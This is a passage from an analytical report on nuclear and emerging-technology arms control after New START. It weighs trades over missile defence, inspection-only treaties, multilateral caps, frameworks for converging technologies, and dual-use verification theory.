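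That would still miss the DF-17 and the shorter-range American gliders. A separate cap could cover them if it adapted SALT II's counting rule to include every missile of a type that a country had tested with a glider. But the cap would count different kinds of weapon as equivalent. The United States would give up non-nuclear missiles meant for regional wars, while Russia and China would give up nuclear ones that they regard as insurance against American defences.

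Some analysts doubt that nuclear gliders need their own limit, because ballistic missiles can already reach the same targets and Russia has far more of them than any present defence could stop. The case for a limit is stronger in a crisis, when each side may want to fire first if both have weapons that can quickly destroy important, well-defended targets. But the Congressional Research Service warns that countries may refuse to limit gliders without matching limits on missile and air defences, so an agreement may have to trade one for the other.

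### A trade of interceptors for new weapons

Heather Williams examined trades between different kinds of weapon, which she called asymmetric arms control, in a 2019 article on hypersonic gliders. Such trades are attractive because the parties do not need equal numbers of anything. They work best when the two sides' main concerns differ, which was not the case at Reykjavik.

A hypothetical trade between the United States and Russia, with invented numbers, shows what would be involved. Suppose that Russia has 1,500 warheads on missiles, that a fifth would survive a first strike, and that the planned American defence could stop 150. Russia also has 50 new weapons, such as Poseidon torpedoes, that would survive and get around the defence. After an American attack,

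arriving warheads = 1,500 × 0.2 − 150 + 50 = 200

If Russia gives up the 50 new weapons, it will be no worse off as long as the defence can stop only 100 warheads, because 300 − 100 is also 200. Each new weapon is therefore worth one interception.

A treaty would have to limit interceptors, however, and the number of warheads each one can stop depends on where it is based. If the defenders fire two ground-based interceptors at each warhead, intercepting 50 fewer warheads means cutting 100 interceptors. A space-based interceptor is meant to hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases its warheads. If each missile carries five warheads, 50 warheads travel on ten missiles, and 20 interceptors, two at each missile, could stop them all. If only a tenth of the interceptors in orbit are within reach at any moment, the equivalent cut is 200.

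| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| What it gives up | 100 planned interceptors on the ground, or 200 in orbit | 50 new weapons that get around missile defences |
| How the other side could check | Satellites can count interceptor silos. Tracking stations can count objects in orbit, but inspectors might have to visit factories or launch sites to learn which are interceptors. | Satellites can watch the special submarines that carry Poseidon, and tests of the cruise missile are hard to hide. Counting stored weapons would need inspectors. |
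| Why it might refuse | It wants defences against North Korea and China as well, and China would benefit from the cut without giving up anything. | Washington left the ABM Treaty at six months' notice, and rebuilding the new weapons could take years. |

Better detection could also undermine the bargain even if both countries kept their promises. If American sensors found more mobile launchers and the surviving share fell from 0.2 to 0.15, only 225 warheads would survive, of which the defence would stop 100 and 125 would arrive. Russia might therefore ask for a right to reopen the terms, but it would struggle to prove that the share had fallen.

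Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, doubts that Russia and China want such trades. He writes that over several decades they rejected American offers of the restraint they had asked for on missile defence, conventional forces, long-range strike, anti-satellite weapons and cyber operations. The record on missile defence is less one-sided than he suggests. In the 2011 talks, Russia wanted a legally binding guarantee that American defences would not be used against its missiles, and it turned down a weaker American offer of cooperation and political assurances.

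### Plans in place of limits

Linton Brooks, the chief American negotiator of START I, has proposed a less demanding arrangement in which the United States and Russia would show each other their missile defence plans for the next ten years and promise three years' notice of any change. Neither would have to limit its defences.

A government that does not know how many interceptors its rival will have in ten years may build for the worst case now. If its rival promises three years' warning, it can wait, because it could add reserve warheads to its missiles before the new interceptors were ready. In the example above, Russia could answer a defence that stopped 50 more warheads by adding 250, of which a fifth would survive. The promise works if Russia can add them within three years.

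Outsiders could compare the plans with American budget documents and satellite images of interceptor sites. The United States would give up little, since it already publishes much of this information. Critics could still object that the plans would help an enemy design its attack, and a president might not want to wait three years in an emergency.

Golden Dome makes the proposal both more useful and harder to carry out. In May 2025 Trump said the system would be ready in about three years, which is as long as the notice period. Once a factory was producing interceptors for orbit, their number could also grow faster than the number of silos in Alaska, so the two countries might need to give notice of production as well as deployment. A plan that showed a very large defence would not reassure Moscow and would only help Russian planners work out how much to build.

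### Inspections without ceilings

Albertson wants a legally binding treaty between the United States and Russia based on inspections and exchanges of information, with no numerical limits. Leaving out limits avoids the argument about how many warheads the United States needs when it faces two large rivals, and it would leave Washington free to respond to China. Russia could keep its new weapons as long as it declared them.

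Inspections like New START's would be good at detecting large-scale cheating under such a treaty but poor at detecting a few hidden warheads. Suppose that one Russian missile in ten carried more warheads than declared and that inspectors chose ten missiles a year at random. Their chance of finding at least one false declaration would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If only one missile in a hundred carried extra warheads, the chance would be about 10% in one year and 40% over five. But so few extra warheads would hardly alter the balance between forces of this size. Both sides would also have less reason to cheat, since honestly declaring more warheads would break no rule.

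Albertson's treaty would require transparency, which Russia has been least willing to give. From 2023 Russia kept New START's ceilings in principle but stopped exchanging data, and Putin's 2025 offer followed the same pattern. China likes transparency even less. Albertson could reply that a treaty without ceilings protects the United States better than ceilings that nobody can check. He classes many recent proposals as "aspirational" or "performative", meant to set a standard or make a show, and contrasts them with "substantive" ones that serve an urgent security need and involve defence officials from the start. His own proposal fits the "substantive" category more easily from Washington's point of view than from Moscow's.

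### Three powers, or five

In *Four options for arms control after New START*, Amy Woolf (2026), who long covered nuclear weapons for the Congressional Research Service, compares broader courses of action. The United States could seek a comprehensive new treaty with Russia or, in the meantime, a mutual promise to keep to the old ceilings. She warns that such a promise might not serve American interests if it came without monitoring or slowed the response to China. The United States could also try to bring China into negotiations, which she thinks is unlikely to happen, although talks on avoiding escalation might lead to something more. Or it could put arms control aside and concentrate on modernising its forces.

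Woolf prefers a looser framework in which national leaders meet and groups of experts work out practical measures of restraint, while the United States continues to modernise. This suits Trump's taste for summits and does not require anyone to agree on how many interceptors are worth one torpedo. The Shenzhen meeting was a partial test. It brought the leaders together and produced a promise of dialogue, but no timetable for the expert work her plan depends on.

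The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States, Russia and China could each voluntarily stay below 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the old New START limit. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would be unlikely to exceed that limit even if it loaded every launcher it has. China would have the same limit as the other two and room to grow, so the proposal would not lock it into a smaller force. But a cap on missiles and bombers would not stop a country from adding warheads to each missile, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after 1972, and there would be no formal system for verifying compliance.

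Kimball proposes that Britain and France join the United States, Russia and China in freezing the size of their nuclear forces, and that all five promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. This would meet Russia's demand about the European arsenals and close the gap left by the 700 cap. However, France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. China would also have to accept the frozen ratio, which it rejects.

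### Working around new technology

George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment favours working around emerging technologies instead of negotiating over them. The difficulties with the hypothetical trade help explain the appeal. Governments cannot easily define an AI targeting system or a sensor network, they do not want to reveal how well theirs work, and any agreed definition may be out of date within a few years. They can still decide how many nuclear weapons they have, where to put them and how quickly they must be able to launch them. A country worried about satellites finding its mobile launchers could move more warheads to submarines without an agreement on satellites.

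Such choices raise s directly, and nobody has to verify them. They require the rival to give up nothing, so it has no reason to refuse. But working around a technology can mean building more weapons. China is expanding its arsenal partly to ensure that enough missiles survive attacks guided by American sensors and get past American interceptors, and that expansion is Washington's main reason for rejecting the old limits. Submarines would be less provocative than new silos, but only a country with quiet submarines and safe waters to hide them in can rely on them.

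## Proposals for one framework covering all converging technologies

Some scholars want a single set of international rules for all converging technologies, which would be far broader than any control governments have tried. Others think governments would never agree to one and should keep writing rules for particular dangers. A further problem, identified in research on past agreements, is that the technologies hardest to separate also tend to be the hardest to inspect.

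### The case for converging rules

Dirk Helbing, a computational social scientist in Zurich, and Marcello Ienca, who works on medical ethics in Munich, make the broadest case in *Why converging technologies need converging international regulation* (2024). The paper covers technology in general, and weapons are a small part of it. It discusses brain implants, nanoparticles, gene editing and pills that report whether a patient has taken them, as well as what happens as sensors and computers spread into living bodies.

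Some proponents of a single framework argue that field-by-field rules have become ineffective for three reasons. Most rules cover one field or one technology, such as medical devices or AI, but a brain implant that runs on AI belongs to both. Safety tests also miss some new dangers. Regulators check brain implants for infection and bleeding, for example, but not for changes in a patient's sense of identity. And binding laws such as the EU's AI Act stop at borders, while the technologies' effects cross them.

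Two of the ten recommendations deal directly with weapons. One is to inspect uses of converging technologies for violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and to consider extending the biological weapons convention now that living and digital systems are merging. The other is to examine military uses of nanomaterials, and of techniques that control cells with light, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its protocols already restrict lasers designed to blind and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect.

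Helbing and Ienca's remaining recommendations concern safety, privacy and politics. They want states to punish hacking a body at least as severely as hacking computer infrastructure. Nanotechnology placed in the body should be removable or degradable. People should have rights to mental privacy and control their own data, and vulnerable groups should have more say in decisions. Finally, Helbing and Ienca recommend new institutions because they do not fully trust any existing one to carry out the other recommendations.

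Most of this programme is less unified than the paper's title suggests. Several of the ten recommendations would extend an existing law or principle within its own field, and Helbing and Ienca suggest starting with legal action in international courts. The result would be separate rules that are better linked, and a common framework would come later, if at all.

Their evidence is also thinner for weapons than for medicine. They reviewed the scientific literature, starting from a search that returned 5,464 papers. Such a review can show that many researchers worry about gaps between rules, but not that the gaps have caused the rules to fail. Their main example of failure is that the United Nations has not agreed on rules for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human involvement. But Altmann (2020), in *Technology, Arms Control and World Order*, blames that deadlock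 on opposition from militarily important states. The same states would have to agree to a wider framework. The Biological Weapons Convention already covers new combinations of technology because its ban depends on purpose, not on the technology used.

### Assessing a weapon before anyone deploys it

Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist and peace researcher, favours preventive arms control, which means assessing a possible military technology before armed forces deploy it and limiting it if the dangers are serious. He asks whether each technology could undermine existing treaties or the laws of war, start an arms race, tempt a state to attack first, or harm people, society or the environment even in peacetime. Some past agreements, including the nuclear test treaties and the ABM Treaty, had preventive elements.

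Altmann discusses ten fields, from missile defence and cyber warfare to gene editing and the physical enhancement of soldiers. Considering them together, he finds problems that a study of any single field could miss. Several of the technologies are becoming cheaper and easier to obtain, several could help conventional forces threaten nuclear ones, and nearly all shorten the time for decisions. An ordinary cruise missile takes about 80 minutes to fly 1,500 kilometres, while a hypersonic one takes 9 to 15. Missiles fired from an uncrewed craft already close to its target would arrive within seconds. If two fleets of autonomous weapons faced each other at such close range, both sides would have to program them to react at once, and a false alarm could start a "flash war".

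He would assess technologies together under preventive arms control but mostly limit them separately. He would ban autonomous weapons and space weapons, withdraw hypersonic missiles, restore strict limits on missile defence and add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. For general technologies such as 3D printing, he would limit only the most dangerous military applications. A broader limit would need inspections at any time and place and extensive monitoring of data traffic, which he thinks armed forces, industry and the public would find hard to accept.

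In 2020, Altmann thought the prospects were poor. He saw the American pursuit of military superiority as a main cause of the arms race, and estimated that the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of the world's spending on military research and development. His plan relies on the United States giving up its lead in the hope that Russia and China will follow.

A newer group of proposals focuses on AI because it affects so many other dangers. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design regulations. According to Arms Control Today, which published the article, the organisers of their new initiative want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before present choices restrict future ones. One reason to include the companies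 is that they usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, according to *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software.

This is more manageable than a framework for everything, since a small number of companies build the most capable models. But those companies know much more about what their own models can do than about what an army can do by combining a model with its sensors and missiles. Many of the interactions that worry strategists come from such combinations.

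### Fitting each control to its problem

In *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (2024), Anna Péczeli of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory considers it "highly unlikely" that one agreement could cover all emerging technologies, even if it were limited to a fairly short list of those with strategic effects. Péczeli would instead fit controls to specific technologies, applications or effects. A cap on hypersonic gliders, for instance, limits a technology. A promise not to hack nuclear command systems limits one application of cyber operations. Advance notice of missile tests targets an effect, the mistaken belief that an attack has begun.

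She would use treaties mainly for weapons and launchers that governments can count, and informal promises for AI and cyber operations, which are hard to count or inspect. One of her smaller suggestions is for the United States to invite Russian observers to measure the speed of its interceptors in Europe with Russian instruments, to show that they are too slow to catch Russian intercontinental missiles. Other measures would start from what a country has already decided not to do, as the naval treaties partly did in 1922. The United States has no plans for nuclear-armed hypersonic weapons, so it would give up little by promising not to build them, and the promise might discourage other countries from doing so.

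One of Péczeli's two strategies is for the United States and its allies to propose these measures as a set and invite Russia and China to join. She also points to the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016, where each government could choose which "gift baskets" of commitments to sign. This kind of package avoids what happened at Reykjavik, where a dispute over one item held up the others. But it gives up the main advantage of linkage, since a government can accept the items that require no concessions from it and ignore the rest.

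Controls designed for separate problems can each look safe but be unsafe together, as the treaties were in the invented example of 1,000 warheads, so somebody has to compare them. The closest Péczeli's plan comes to such a comparison is a working group in which the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would discuss emerging technologies and how each country sees the threats from them. She expects little progress until the great powers trust one another more and are willing to negotiate restraints.

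### Telling military from civilian uses

Political scientists have also asked whether some technologies are harder to limit than others, regardless of politics. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) starts from a trade-off that Jane Vaynman and Andrew Coe examined in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement must reveal enough for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that it exposes weaknesses an enemy could attack. If no form of inspection does both, two states may keep arming even though both would gain from a limit.

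Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain how technology affects this trade-off. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on the technology's physical features, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more inspection an agreement needs.

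Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology is cheap and has many uses. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector learns beyond what the inspection is meant to check. An inspector checking that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones could also learn how the country would produce other military drones in wartime, as well as trade secrets about batteries and motors.

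They applied the theory to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five of these changed so much over time that they count as two episodes each, which makes 29. The table counts the episodes in which states reached some agreement, according to their coding:

| Easy to tell apart? | Integration | Episodes | With an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
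| Yes | High | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| No | Low | 6 | 3 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| No | High | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". The only agreement in this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Of the episodes they studied, 23 strongly supported their theory, one moderately supported it, and five neither supported nor contradicted it.

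Nuclear technology shows how low integration can make inspection easier to accept. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so only inspection can show which it is doing. States accepted international inspectors partly because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but raised no concern about military secrets outside that field.

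By contrast, civilian and military space technology became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, needed no inspections. By the late 1970s the same spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or to sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States refused because it regarded the shuttle as civilian. A 1984 Reagan administration report gave both of the theory's reasons against a ban, that nobody could verify one without inspections and that inspections would reveal too much.

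These talks failed in 1978–79, in 1981–82 and again in 1987–89. The timing strengthens the theory, because the same two governments signed SALT II in 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987, but other explanations remain possible. In the 1980s Washington was protecting its missile defence programme, SDI, and Altmann notes that the beam weapons proposed for SDI would have been even better at destroying satellites. Washington therefore had a reason to oppose a ban whether or not it could be verified.

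The coding is open to question too. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same ratings, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, low military integration and high civilian integration. But they place chemistry with the technologies that states can inspect, and biology in the dead zone. This placement matches what happened to the two conventions, but the variables do not explain it. If biology were grouped with chemistry, the four episodes left in the dead zone would all lack an agreement, but the Biological Weapons Convention would then count against the prediction that states accept intrusive inspections for such technologies.

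They also treat the lack of any limit on motor vehicles as strong support, although they record no attempt to negotiate one. Even a very narrow agreement counts, so the 16 out of 16 in the table is weak evidence of how tightly states limited those weapons.

### What integration does to joint control

Technologies that interact are usually integrated. If the same AI software searches satellite images, guides drones and plans supplies, limiting drones alone will miss much of the danger. This integration is the reason for wanting a joint rule, but it also gives governments a reason to keep inspectors away from the software.

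Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government puts the benefit of limiting its rival's AI targeting software at 10, and the harm from opening its own software to inspectors at 2 for each other system that uses it. The government would sign if three other systems used the software, because the harm would be 6, but refuse if eight did, because the harm would be 16. A rule covering all eight systems might be worth more than 10, as supporters of joint control could argue, but the extra benefit depends on predictions about how the systems will interact, while inspections would expose secrets from the first visit.

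States have inspected highly integrated technology when one side had no choice but to accept. After the First World War, the victors sent inspectors into German industry, where many of some 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods. Vaynman and Volpe cite the historian Richard Shuster's finding that the firm Rhein-Metall managed to make artillery under the guise of developing railways. The inspectors had to return repeatedly and without warning, which Germany accepted because it had lost the war. A framework that great powers join voluntarily could not rely on such compulsion.

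One way round the problem is to limit a shared input such as computing power, since inspectors would not need to know whether a data centre was training a chatbot or a targeting system. They would still have to count chips in buildings that hold other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's results do not show whether this could work, because they left out components and tools that are not weapons, including semiconductors and high-performance computers. They rated both as highly integrated, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, but thought that including them would make the theory look stronger than it was, since states had gained little from limiting them in the first place.

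For AI, they expect limits on military capabilities to fail even after the technology's effects become clearer. They suggest managing behaviour instead, as advocates of behavioural arms control do. States can observe many actions without seeing inside the systems that produced them, but they can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

### Why governments wait

The five technologies that Vaynman and Volpe count twice suggest that timing matters. Three of them, in space, biology and drones, moved into the dead zone. The other two, early firearms and rockets, became easier to tell from their civilian counterparts. Rockets did so when the superpowers began putting missiles in underground silos while launching spacecraft from large open pads. A proposed missile freeze had failed in 1964 because Moscow rejected inspections, but by the 1970s the two sides could agree without them.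 Waiting helped in that case, but for technologies that companies are spreading through the economy, early agreement looks easier to verify.

In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Justin Canfil argues that states rarely restrict a technology in advance because doing so appeals only to unusually far-sighted states that suspect their lead will be short. He supports this with two little-known cases, weather weapons and systems for launching missiles from the deep sea, and with data on such agreements since 1850. The history of MIRVs fits the argument fairly well, because the White House used its lead while it lasted and wanted limits only once the Soviet Union was catching up.

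Under either Altmann's plan or a single framework, early limits on many technologies at once would require several powers to expect, at the same time, that they would lose their leads. A country that is ahead in AI and behind in hypersonic weapons might accept limits on the first in exchange for limits on the second, but it would have to judge the value of both before anyone knew what they could do.

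According to a more political explanation that Uppsala University published in September 2026, verified arms control requires mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel highly vulnerable. On this view, such a moment lasted from the late Cold War until post-Soviet optimism collapsed, and the question for autonomous weapons is whether governments can create another. Trust probably helps with intrusive inspections, which became possible only in the late 1980s, but it explains less about the 1972 agreements, which two distrustful rivals signed because they could check compliance by satellite.

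### Who would run it

Helbing and Ienca consider the United Nations, the World Economic Forum and the World Health Organization as possible hosts, but object that these bodies should have solved most of the problems by now if they were suitable. They therefore suggest a new specialised organisation or consortium, but do not say what powers it would have over states.

Abbott (2011) pointed out that only a few international bodies can adopt regulations that apply to states, and then in narrow circumstances and usually with a right to opt out. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2013) considered possible hosts for a treaty on emerging technologies and judged UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, excellent for discussion but unlikely to draft a treaty. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a working party on converging technologies, but Helbing and Ienca say it has not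 led to binding rules.

The body with the widest membership, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, deals only with AI. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and meets again in New York in May 2027. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes it as the first international forum on AI to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society.

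Governments could also begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general principles and creates a forum, to which states add detailed protocols later. Such treaties are common in environmental law, and the 1980 convention on conventional weapons has a similar structure. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* calls for standing international frameworks that would regulate in advance instead of reacting. But making protocols easy to add does not ensure that governments will want them. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the 1980 convention since 2014 without agreeing on limits.

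The drafters would also have to decide how precise to be. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) argues that attempts to remove ambiguity from international law can make it harder to apply to new technologies. It distinguishes flexible wording that leads to disputes from flexible wording that does not. It tests the idea with an experiment and two new chemical weapons, one of them the type of nerve agent used in Salisbury. Broad wording is therefore not a drawback in itself. But a text covering every converging technology would need words that governments understand in the same way across biology, computing and missiles, and even the lawyers of a single government could not agree on what the ABM Treaty meant for missile defences.

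A single organisation could notice combinations of technologies more easily than separate ones. Ten technologies make 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2), so ten separate bodies would need 45 links between them to consider every pair. A single membership would also avoid the mismatch between bodies that SIPRI described in *Bio Plus X*. However, if the organisation worked by consensus, one government could block decisions on every technology at once, whereas Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement does not extend to the Australia Group.

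A single organisation could also arrange trades between fields, such as restraint in space for restraint in cyber operations. Governments can already make such trades in ordinary negotiations, and the talks of the 1980s show how easily disagreement on one subject can delay agreement on another.

The greatest difficulty would be inspection. Vaynman and Volpe note that the isolation of a technology such as nuclear power protects a country's other secrets, because inspectors there see little else. Separate inspectors preserve some of that protection even when the technologies are connected. An organisation that inspected biological laboratories, AI software and drone factories could use the combined results to work out how a country planned to use these technologies together. A government that would accept each inspection on its own might refuse to let one organisation hold all the findings.

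A body that assessed combinations but had no inspectors would avoid this. It could study public information, tell the existing treaty bodies where their rules leave gaps, and let each of them write and verify its own rules. That is much less than Helbing and Ienca want, but more than the separate scientific board that SIPRI's researchers proposed for biological weapons. The body would depend on armed forces and companies telling it about combinations they would often rather keep secret.
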